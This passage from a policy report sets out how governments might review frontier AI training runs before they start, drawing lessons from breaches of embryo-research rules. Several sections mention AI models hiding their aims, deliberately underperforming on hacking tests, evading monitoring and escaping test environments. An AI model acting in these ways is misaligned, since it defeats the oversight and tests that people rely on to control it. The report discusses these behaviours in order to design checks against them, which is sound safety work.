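Forecasts based on past skill trends have also been badly wrong. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half. Task length would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one, so a one-year forecast using the old rate would have been too low by a factor of three.

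Progress doesn't speed up in all skills at once either. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. Anyone forecasting a skill therefore needs to know which tasks the company plans to train its model on.

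### What an application could contain

| Part | What the developer supplies | What a reviewer can check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended uses, and why an existing or smaller model would not do | How well existing models perform those uses |
| Compute and data | Planned compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning; sources of data, including other models' outputs | Chip bookings; samples of the data |
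| Forecast abilities | Loss and scores on named dangerous skills, each with a range | The trial models, which outside testers can test again |
| Security of the weights | Who can reach them, and how the company would notice a theft | The controls themselves, through inspection and a simulated attack |
| Tests during training | Which tests, at what points, by whom | Whether the testers have the access and time they need |
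| Conditions for stopping | Results that would halt the run, and the person who would halt it | A shutdown drill |
| Internal use | Which staff and AI agents may use the model, for what, and how soon | Access controls |

Data deserves at least as much attention as compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of data and training recipes published between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Their runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the American thresholds, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. But Faisal also reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A reviewer who looked mainly at compute would underestimate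 such models, and the law might not require an application for them.

The developer should also describe its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised Kaplan's post. A reviewer can look for such faults before training, without predicting anything about the finished model.

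If approval depends on a modest forecast, the developer has a reason to make its model look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model altered so that it could never write the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but be almost as useful as before. Auditors who read the training code would catch this, but a company might instead split text into tokens in an unusual way, or add data that raised the loss, and it would be hard to tell whether the company was cheating. A test set chosen by an outside body would help, and Larsen and colleagues think such a body could make one fairly easily.

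Suggested waiting times before internal use vary widely. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei wants a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest about nine months. Waiting does not by itself make a model safer, so the application should list the tests that the company will finish in that time.

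### Four standards of decision

Necessity, the HFEA's main test, would stop a run that merely duplicated an existing model, but it would stop few others.

A reviewer could instead ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flowchart for approving civilian AI models, puts this question near the end of development, after experts have tried to provoke harmful behaviour and members of the public have seen demonstrations. That is sensible, because before training both the benefits and the risks would be guesses, and the company would be much better at describing the benefits than the risks.

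The third possibility is a limit on risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. They think such a standard would be ideal if the government could run it well. It would let a company reduce its risk however it liked, for example by using a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. But they admit that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for government malice or incompetence.

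The example limit of 1% a month is much less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed just below it every month would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). With three such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe that year would be about 30%, if their risks were independent. A legislature could set a far lower limit, but no assessor can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk for an event that has never happened.

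The developer could also present a safety case arguing that it would keep control of a model more capable than it expects. It cannot credibly argue before training that the model will be harmless. Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is a concrete measurement. The reviewer can make a safety case harder to game by accepting only claims that an inspector can test, such as "nobody can copy the weights out of the data centre in less than six months", and rejecting claims like "we take security seriously".

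The safety case looks like the best basis for the first decision, provided that the company designs its precautions for the top of the forecast range rather than the middle. Reviewers can then express the maximum risk as limits on test scores during training, which are cruder than a probability but measurable. They can leave assessing the benefits until the model exists.

### A fictional application

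Avin's flowchart is a pattern for approval in stages. In it, a developer needs permission before training a high-risk model, and training a very high-risk one is a serious crime. The developer starts with a small version, which outsiders evaluate, then trains larger ones step by step and submits each for testing. If something unexpected and dangerous appears, the developer stops, tells the regulator and publishes a careful warning to other developers.

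Suppose a company called Larkfield applies on March 1 to train a model called L5, starting on June 1. Larkfield wants L5 to write software and carry out long office tasks, which its current model, L4, often loses track of. It plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. With 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, pre-training will take about 58 days. The committee has never approved a run this large, so the application gets a full review.

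From the three trial runs in the earlier example, Larkfield forecasts a loss of 0.75, give or take 0.02. It also has to forecast how L5 will do on 200 professional hacking exercises. L4 solves 30% of them, and Larkfield expects L5 to solve 45% after reinforcement learning, with a range of 35% to 55%.

Two outside specialists retest the trial models and agree with the forecast of loss. But they notice that Larkfield assumes reinforcement learning will add as much skill as it did for L4, although L5 will get three times as much of this training. They raise the top of the range to 75%. Larkfield objects that they have no real basis for that number. The committee agrees that it is a guess, but requires security suited to a model that solves 75%, because the cost of better security is small compared with the harm that the theft of such a model might cause.

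Inspectors then visit the data centre. L5's weights will take up 2 terabytes, and any of 400 employees could copy them in an afternoon. Larkfield agrees to cut the number of employees with access to 40 and to limit traffic out of the training cluster to 10 gigabytes a day, so that copying all the weights would take 200 days. Larkfield had also planned to use L5 in its own research immediately after training, and the committee makes it wait 30 days.

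On May 10 the committee approves the first 40% of pre-training, on these conditions:

| Stage | What Larkfield must do | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Resist a simulated theft; shut down the run within ten minutes in a drill | Failing either test |
| 10% of pre-training, about day 6 | Report the loss; let outside testers briefly train a copy in hacking and test it | Loss outside 0.80–0.84, or a score above 45% |
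| 40% of pre-training, about day 23 | Repeat these tests; test whether the copy can evade monitoring | Loss outside 0.76–0.80, a score above 55%, successful evasion, or no approval for the rest |
| Each fifth of reinforcement learning | Test L5 itself for hacking and evasion | A score above 75%, or any attempt to leave the test environment |
| Before internal use | Wait 30 days and complete all the tests | Any result the committee has not accepted |

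The loss has both a lower and an upper limit. An unexpectedly low loss suggests a stronger model than Larkfield planned for, and an unexpectedly high one may mean that something has gone wrong or that somebody is manipulating the measurement.

At the first checkpoint, the loss is 0.82 and the copy solves 31% of the exercises, so training continues. Testing takes four days, so Larkfield begins the next tests on day 19 to avoid leaving its chips idle on day 23. The loss is now 0.78, exactly as forecast, but the copy solves 61% of the exercises. The executive on duty stops the run that night, and Larkfield uses the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

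Larkfield traces the jump, which did not show up in the loss, to a large collection of security reports in the most recent training data. Removing the remaining reports will not undo what L5 has already learned, so the committee also forbids hacking exercises in reinforcement learning and adds a test at 60%. It then approves the rest of pre-training, which resumes after 12 days. If the score exceeds 75% at any later stage, Larkfield must stop again and submit a new application.

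Avin acknowledges a serious gap in checkpoints. His blueprint doesn't deal with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, if it emerges without warning between steps. A model that deliberately did badly on the hacking exercises would pass every stage of Larkfield's approval. The tests of whether a model can evade monitoring address this danger, and Kaplan wants developers to track the same ability, but a model good enough at deception might pass those tests too.

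### Guesswork, delay and secrecy

Critics can fairly say that reviewers would be guessing about a model's skills, and the record of past forecasts suggests they would often be wrong. But much of Larkfield's review concerned things that already existed, such as the number of people who could copy the weights. The committee also only had to decide in May how far Larkfield could go before another review, not whether L5 would be dangerous.

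Reviewers could learn from their mistakes if the committee compared each forecast with the finished model. If developers give ranges that they expect to be right 90% of the time, about 18 results out of 20 should fall inside them, and the committee should be more skeptical of a developer whose results keep landing above its ranges. The committee can't check refusals this way, because a model that is never trained has no results. It should therefore prefer approving a small first stage of training to refusing the application, unless the first stage would be dangerous.

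Delay is a stronger objection. In Epoch AI's list of record ability scores, GPT-5 took the lead on August 7, 2025, and five more models had taken it by March 5, 2026, an average of one every six weeks. At that rate, the lead would change nearly three times during a four-month review. The review would not delay every new model, though. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, was a version of GPT-5 that used more computing power on each answer, and quick notification would be enough for that kind of change. Larkfield lost no time in the initial review because it applied three months early.

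At least one leading company has decided that it can wait. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. It has also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing the frontier. No particular incident prompted the delay. In effect, Anthropic has applied two of the tests in an application to itself and postponed the run until it can do better on them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would still seem fast at a slower pace, and that risk prevention needs the time to catch up. A company that waits alone may lose its place to a competitor, so a review that applied to every developer would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

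But a delay may gain less time than it seems to. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies cannot train stronger models but can keep improving their methods, they accumulate unused progress. The companies may catch up very quickly once the limit is lifted, and somebody may steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm. Because methods keep improving, the plan for a single run can be out of date by the time the committee approves it. Larkfield might find a better method in April and want to use it in June. The committee should treat that as a change to the application and ask for new trial runs, even though the compute stays the same.

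The objection about secrecy is also partly right. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. These disclosures show that companies can share more than they used to, but a loss curve reveals how good a model is and very little about how to make it, which an application would explain. If Patel and Han are right about the importance of data, the details of the training data would be the most useful part of the application to a reviewer and also the most useful to a competitor.

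Reviewers can read the sensitive parts of an application without taking them away. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. A regulator could send its specialists into each company in the same way and forbid them to work for a competitor for two years afterwards. It should not collect every developer's training recipe in one office, where a single theft would expose them all. The documents could stay with the developer while the regulator kept a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anybody changes the file. Investigators could later establish what the company had told the committee and whether it had trained the model it described.

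## How breaches happened and who found them

A developer could describe one training run to a committee and carry out another, or start training without applying. Embryo researchers have done much the same with their reviewers. Four notorious cases, and one lapse at a licensed British clinic, are documented well enough to compare. The useful points of comparison are which rule applied, who was supposed to enforce it, who discovered the breach, and what the people involved did and what happened to them.

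### Splitting embryos at George Washington University

On October 13, 1993, the reproductive biologist Jerry Hall told a fertility conference in Montreal that his team at George Washington University had separated the cells of very early human embryos and grown the cells into new embryos. The conference gave his paper a prize. The team made 48 new embryos from 17 originals, according to *Ethical and Policy Issues in Human Embryo Twinning* (2009). The originals were too abnormal to become babies, and the team discarded everything within six days.

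Rebecca Kolberg, a journalist who had covered the session, sent the story to her news service's clients. Ten days later Hall and Robert Stillman, who directed the university's IVF clinic, were defending the experiment on national television, according to BioWorld. The same article reported that the university's IRB had cleared the study, but McCarthy explains in *When OPRR Comes Calling* that the board received the protocol only after the team had finished the work.

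Federal regulations required a board to approve research on human subjects before it began. Hall had no federal money, but most large research institutions had promised the government to apply the regulations to all such research, whoever paid for it. The Office for Protection from Research Risks, part of NIH, administered the rules and relied on each institution's board to apply them. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin changed her view of the experiment's ethics when she learned that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

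No rule addressed embryo splitting itself. Joe Massey, a fertility doctor in Atlanta who was studying the same technique, had sought advice the previous winter. The fertility society's ethics committee referred him to a national advisory board, which declined to help because his work wasn't federally funded.

A university inquiry criticised the research, as Science News' *University Probe Faults ‘Cloning’ Research* (1994) reported. In June 1994 the university's president ordered Hall to destroy all his data. Six months later it was unclear whether he had done so, according to Deseret News' *university to destroy cloning project data* (1994). The penalty was odd because, although it denied Hall further use of his results, he had already announced the main finding, and an investigator who later wanted to check what he had done would have had less evidence.

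### Federal equipment in an embryo laboratory

The geneticist Mark Hughes helped pioneer the testing of embryos for inherited disease before they are placed in the womb. In 1996 he held a post at Georgetown University and also worked with NIH's genome centre. He knew the rules on federal money better than most scientists because he had sat on NIH's embryo research panel in 1994, as BioWorld noted at the time.

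By then the Dickey-Wicker Amendment was in force. Hughes tested DNA from embryo cells in a private laboratory, but some of the equipment belonged to NIH and some of the researchers were NIH-paid fellows. He maintained that analysing DNA from a single cell was not embryo research. NIH disagreed and cut ties with him in late 1996. It appears to have learned of the work from research fellows in his laboratory, although his field was small and his interest in embryo testing was known.

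In February 1997 the government then wrote to every institution that held its grants. In *Directive on Human Embryo Research*, Callahan (1997) reminded officials that scientists could not use "NIH resources", including freezers and salaries as well as grants, for the prohibited work. He also reminded them that any publication based on federally supported work, whether or not it involved embryos, had to state that support and what proportion of the work it had covered. He asked institutions to do the same in their press releases, which they controlled even where a journal had its own policy.

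Callahan did not mention Hughes, and he announced no inspections or new penalty. The disclosure rule might still help to expose a breach, because anybody who read a paper on human embryos that acknowledged an NIH grant could ask how the researchers had kept the money separate. But the rule depends on scientists being honest about their funding, and it works only after the experiment. When the Department of Health and Human Services put the letter online, it added that Congress had renewed the ban for 1998 and widened the definition of an embryo.

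Hughes lost his federal support but continued his career, moving to Wayne State University in Detroit. MDedge, a medical news site, later introduced him as a leading international scholar and the director of a genetics institute in the same city.

### Hwang Woo-suk's missing stem cells

In 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in the journal *Science* that he had cloned a human embryo and grown stem cells from it. The next year he reported 11 more stem cell lines, each matched to a patient. The false results seemed to solve the hardest problem in the field, and South Korea treated him as a national hero.

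He had no such cell lines. His team had fabricated the data, partly by sending two samples of the same patient's cells for DNA testing and labelling one as cloned stem cells. The papers reported using 427 eggs, but investigators later found that he had collected more than 2,000. Some came from paid donors, and two from junior researchers in his own laboratory. Mark Souder, who chaired an American congressional subcommittee's hearing in March 2006, said there that assistants had been coerced, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Stem Cell Research Subject of Subcommittee Hearing*.

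A South Korean law in force from January 2005 required a licence for cloning research and banned trade in eggs. Much of the egg collection took place before then, when it was subject only to general ethical standards and the approval of local committees, which relied on what Hwang told them. As late as November 24, 2005, the health ministry used a report from his own university's committee to announce that the donations had broken neither the law nor ethical guidelines.

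Others had already been trying to expose him. A *Nature* reporter had raised questions about the egg donors in May 2004. In June 2005 Ryu Young-joon, a former member of the team and a co-author of the 2004 paper, contacted the television programme *PD Notebook*. The programme broadcast its report on the eggs in November, and angry viewers drove away its advertisers. In December, anonymous scientists on a Korean website pointed out duplicated photographs and suspiciously similar DNA results in the 2005 paper. The university began a serious investigation only after that, and took about a month to establish that the results in both papers were false.

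The university dismissed Hwang. In 2009 a court convicted him of embezzling research money and obtaining eggs illegally, but acquitted him of obtaining research money by fraud. It gave him a suspended prison sentence. Ryu, who had been right, lost his hospital job when his identity became known and went into hiding with his family.

### Forged approval in Shenzhen

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced on YouTube the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The intended benefit was small, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. The editing could also have caused unintended changes that the girls could pass on to their children.

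China's health ministry had prohibited gene editing in fertility treatment in 2003. The ministry had learned from a conference abstract that a team had achieved the first pregnancy in China from a technique that moves the nucleus of one fertilised egg into another. None of the three fetuses survived. The ministry responded with new guidelines that also covered gene editing. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* explains that such guidelines are harder to enforce than a statute, although the ministry's successor certifies and monitors fertility clinics.

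According to the official findings quoted in *Making sense of it all*, He Jiankui "deliberately evaded supervision" and used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, he had others take the blood tests in their place. The ethics committee could not have stopped him by asking better questions, since the signatures on its approval were forged, but the clinic might have stopped him by phoning the committee to confirm the approval.

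Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public Chinese registry and published the story on November 25, hours before He Jiankui's own announcement spread around the world. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and at least one had heard about the pregnancy. *The Scientist* covered their role in "The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies". Some had urged him not to go ahead, but none had alerted the public, and it wasn't obvious which authority a foreign colleague should have told.

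In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It convicted him and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, because they had no medical licences. A qualified doctor who had done the same thing might have been harder to prosecute. China changed its criminal code in 2021 to make implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime in itself.

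### Errors at a licensed clinic

In March 2024 the HFEA suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre, part of a public hospital in London, after three incidents in which freezing errors led to the loss of embryos. The case is milder than the others because Homerton was a treatment clinic and nobody had set out to break a rule. It still shows how the HFEA, which also licenses embryo research under the same Act, responds to a failure.

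The clinic had already identified the problem and begun an investigation with outside experts. British clinics must report serious incidents to the HFEA, so staff did not need to go to the press. The HFEA can't issue fines, but suspension gives a clinic a strong reason to fix its freezers. This one took effect at once and stopped the clinic from accepting new patients, while existing patients could complete their treatment.

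### Who found out

| Case | Main rule | Who was meant to enforce it | What happened | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington, 1993 | Board approval before research | University board; NIH office | Team split embryos first and applied afterwards | Conference paper and journalist; late protocol | Order to destroy the data |
| Hughes, 1996 | No federal resources for the work | NIH and grantee institutions | NIH equipment and fellows in an embryo laboratory | Research fellows, apparently | Loss of federal support |
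| Hwang, 2004–06 | Scientific honesty; egg rules, law from 2005 | Ethics committees; health ministry; journal | Invented cell lines; improper egg collection | Former colleague, journalists, anonymous scientists | Dismissal; suspended sentence |
| He, 2018 | Ministry guidelines against gene editing | Ethics committee; health authorities | Gene-edited babies; forged approval | Journalist and his own publicity | Three years in prison; fine |
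| Homerton, 2023–24 | Licence conditions | HFEA | Embryos lost through freezing errors | The clinic itself | Suspended licence |

As far as is publicly known, none of these five failures first came to light through a routine inspection. Most were revealed by colleagues, journalists or the scientists' own publications. In two cases the scientist announced the experiment himself because he expected praise. Matthew Cobb says in Distillations, a podcast from the Science History Institute, that He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize.

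The American and Chinese cases are not evidence that inspection fails, because nobody was regularly inspecting the relevant laboratories. These cases are also famous partly because journalists found them. When a board quietly stops an unapproved study, few people hear about it. McCarthy, writing about ordinary breaches of the federal rules, says that the institution's own board discovers them most often and that reviewers of grant applications find some too. One group of reviewers received a proposal to take brain tissue from healthy volunteers and immediately asked whether any board had approved it.

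There are presumably also breaches that nobody has found. President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics noted that there were no reliable data on how many American researchers were creating embryos solely for research. It knew of one programme, which had made more than a hundred, because the institute had publicised the work. In Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998), the fertility specialist Jamie Grifo said he kept his privately funded embryo work out of public view to avoid a backlash. His work was legal, and a researcher breaking the law would have had at least as much reason to keep quiet.

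Publication is a much weaker safeguard in AI than in embryo research, because a company can profit from a model without explaining how it trained the model. Scientists get credit for an experiment by describing it, so He Jiankui could not become famous without revealing the gene-edited twins. A developer that had skipped review could use the resulting model to write its software for a year without telling anyone.

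### Why the rules failed

The four scandals had different causes, and a remedy for one would often have done nothing for another.

Rules were missing or incomplete in the George Washington case and during Hwang's early egg collection. Massey had asked for guidance and got none, so tougher penalties would not have helped him. The way work was labelled also caused trouble. In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Documents Shed Light on Embryo Work Done at Cornell*, the lawyer George Annas complained that fertility laboratories could describe the same work as research or treatment, "whatever they want when something is questioned". Hughes's defence also relied on a label, and it was not absurd, since the amendment doesn't say whether testing a cell removed from an embryo is research on the embryo. An NIH official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article had seen "startling ignorance" of the human-subject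 rules at some major institutions.

Weak penalties explain Hughes's breach better than He Jiankui's, because someone who expects a Nobel Prize doesn't think much about fines. Hughes risked federal support that his private work could replace, and he continued his work elsewhere. But nothing suggests that he weighed the penalty and decided to risk it. He may have thought he was allowed to do the tests.

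Hwang deceived his committees by leaving eggs out of his reports, and they were also too close to him. The university committee that examined the donations belonged to an institution that gained enormously from his fame. More independent members would have been a good remedy in his case. He Jiankui bypassed review by forging the approval. Catching the forgery required someone to confirm the approval directly with the people who had supposedly signed it.

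An inspector would have had the best chance of detecting Hwang's breach. An inspector in Seoul could have compared hospital records with the 427 eggs reported in the papers, much as the HFEA's inspectors checked embryo numbers at the Crick, and could have asked to see the cell lines. An inspector might also have recognised NIH's equipment in Hughes's laboratory. The experiment at George Washington took only days, so an inspector would have been very lucky to visit in the right week.

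Embryos were lost at Homerton even though the clinic was licensed and regularly inspected, the rule was clear and the penalty was effective. Licensing does not prevent mistakes, but here it meant that the clinic knew whom to tell and the regulator could act without waiting for a prosecutor.

### Disputes over AI companies' promises

Since 2025, AI developers have faced several public accusations of breaking their safety commitments. Most of these concern something outsiders could check, such as a missing report.

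At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document. It published a short one about three weeks later and a longer report after that. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. However, it acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the public did.

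OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That was defensible, because OpenAI already had stronger models, but it meant the company decided which of its own products counted as frontier models.

xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public at that point. xAI published its framework and a report on the model in August.

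A more serious dispute followed after California's SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack abilities as "high". The group said that under OpenAI's published framework, this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

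It is hard to say who was right, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and measured the model against it. The Midas Project could complain, but only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53. The later complaint, that OpenAI had rated Astra as "critical" before specifying the safeguards for such a model, arose for a similar reason. A reviewer who approved the framework beforehand could have settled what its terms meant before either model existed.

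The main dispute about Anthropic concerns a change to a promise. In 2023 it promised not to train models beyond certain levels of ability until it had adequate safeguards, which was the closest any developer had come to a rule about training. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer covered threats from some employees with access to the relevant systems. Critics said Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic described the change as a clarification of which threats the standard was meant to address.

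In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on, and the company promised more regular public reports on risk instead. His argument about competitors had merit. Anthropic has since postponed a training run voluntarily, so dropping the promise did not rule out delays. But a regulator can infer little about what a company will do next year from a commitment the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

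These replies resemble those in the embryo cases. Google called a release experimental, OpenAI said a model was not at the frontier, and Hughes said testing DNA was not embryo research. A law can leave less room for such arguments by defining its terms and requiring developers to ask the reviewer about doubtful cases before they start.

These disputes arose when people read what companies had published and noticed what was missing. None revealed a hidden training run. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to check them. They think California still needs better evaluation and fuller incident reports. Until it has them, the state can check whether a document exists much more easily than whether it is true.

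### Protecting people who report

Ryu's experience is a good reason to have whistleblower protections in place before anyone needs them. He had left Hwang's laboratory, so a law that covered only current employees would not have helped him. The fellows in Hughes's laboratory, who may have reported him, depended on him for their training and references.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who prepares training data and notices thousands of undeclared hacking exercises may not qualify, and would then have to rely on general employment law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. A law on training review should cover anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and data centre employees.

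The FRONTIER Act's July text would have created a confidential channel, open to the public, for reporting incidents to the Commerce Department. But the bill omitted the whistleblower protections in the larger draft it came from, so an employee could have been fired for reporting a dangerous training run.

Money also affects whether staff at frontier companies report breaches, because they often hold shares worth far more than their salaries. Until reporters exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel a departing employee's shares if that person criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce those terms. Rewards such as those in American securities law could offset the financial risk of speaking out. That law gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, which would be $20–60 million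 on a fine of $200 million. Rewards that large would attract some worthless claims, but the regulator would pay only if a tip led to a penalty.

The American scientists who knew about He's plans needed somewhere to report them. A World Health Organization committee later recommended an international channel for reports of unethical gene editing. An AI regulator should likewise accept reports from other countries and from competitors, who may notice that a rival has hired specialists or reserved chips for an unregistered run.

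Honest reports of accidents deserve leniency. American aviation authorities usually don't punish a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake, so pilots report near misses that investigators would otherwise never hear about. A developer could get similar leniency for reporting within 72 hours that a model had escaped its test environment. This should not cover false reports or runs that the company deliberately concealed.

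### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A false record can last for years, as a dispute from the early days of genetic engineering shows. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the gene for rat insulin using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Cook-Deegan's paper on research moratoria reproduces part of a later patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 the trial judge in that case found that the data in the patent had come from the forbidden clones. An appeals court reversed his decision that this made the patent unenforceable, but agreed that the claims in dispute were invalid for another reason. Without the lawsuit, perhaps nobody would have gone back to the laboratory notebooks.

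Digital records can be harder to alter. Suppose a developer closes its training log every night and sends the regulator only the log's digital fingerprint. Each new log begins with the previous night's fingerprint. If somebody changes the day 19 record on day 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the regulator's copy, and putting the new fingerprint into the day 20 log would change every later fingerprint too.

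This method shows that a record has not changed since its creation, but not that it was true when created. Hwang's DNA results would have passed the test, because his team faked the samples before anyone measured them.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to partly verify that a developer trained a model as declared. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector later picks one copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and method, and checks whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. If the developer used other data, the two should not match.

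The inspector can check a run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose a run is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the records for 50 of them are false. Each randomly chosen stretch has a 95% chance of being honest, so 60 checks would catch the developer with a probability of about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Those checks would use 6% of the run's computing power, which is expensive for a run costing $167 million, but ten checks would still catch the developer about 40% of the time. The method cannot detect a second run on chips that the developer never declared, so the regulator would also have to compare the logs with chip purchases, electricity use and the records of cloud companies.

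### Inspectors who can demand answers

Reports and logs are of limited use to a regulator that cannot ask further questions. The July text of FRONTIER required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but specified little about what a report had to contain. It gave the Commerce Department no power to demand documents or compel testimony when investigating an incident, so the department would have depended heavily on what the company chose to explain.

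The United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate computer security failures. The board investigated a major breach at Microsoft and explained its causes in detail, but it had no power to compel evidence and existed only under an executive order. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has powers granted by Congress in statute and has lasted since the 1960s.

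How often inspectors visit matters more for AI than for embryos. If a forbidden run lasts ten weeks and inspectors visit the data centre on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is about 35% with two visits a year and about 92% with 12. Inspectors would still have to recognise what the chips were doing, since a data centre training an unapproved model looks much like one serving customers. Permanent inspectors inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes for testing, would be more likely to detect such a run if they could see the training systems as well as the models submitted to them.

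Permanent inspectors may also come to identify with the company, as some of Hwang's reviewers did with him. There are few independent experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another now works for the Californian office that receives incident reports. Such moves are natural in a young field, but they are a reason to rotate inspectors as well as to restrict where they work afterwards.

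### Penalties for very large companies

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

Even the larger fine may be too small if breaches are hard to detect. If skipping review gives a company a two-month lead worth $500 million in profit, and the regulator catches one such breach in five, the company profits on average unless the fine exceeds $2.5 billion. If the regulator catches half of them, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. Better inspection therefore makes a moderate penalty effective, and courts will impose that more readily than a ruinous one.

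A regulator could also take away what the company gained, as American consumer regulators have done with smaller firms. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model would hurt a company much more than most fines. It would also be harder to carry out than the order to Hall, because the company may have copied the model or used its answers to train others. A registry of each model's origins would help to identify models derived from it. The regulator should keep one secured copy until any investigation is over, to preserve evidence.

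Suspending a developer's permission to train, as the HFEA suspended Homerton's permission to take new patients, would be quick. The developer could keep serving existing customers, which would limit the harm to them, but could not start another run until it had fixed the fault. The delay would reduce the lead it had hoped to gain.

Individuals should face penalties as well. He Jiankui went to prison under a law about medical licences, and Hwang was convicted over money and eggs, because neither country had an offence that fitted the main wrong. A law on AI review should state its central offences plainly: starting a covered run without approval, and knowingly deceiving the reviewer. The July text of FRONTIER would have made it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, but only after the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophe. An executive who concealed a training run would usually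 have done so long before then.

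## Work in private laboratories and other countries

Much work on embryos was unregulated. In the United States, the ban on federal funding left private clinics and companies free to do work that federal grants could not pay for. Scientists and companies that disliked one country's law could also look for another country to work in.

### What private money paid for

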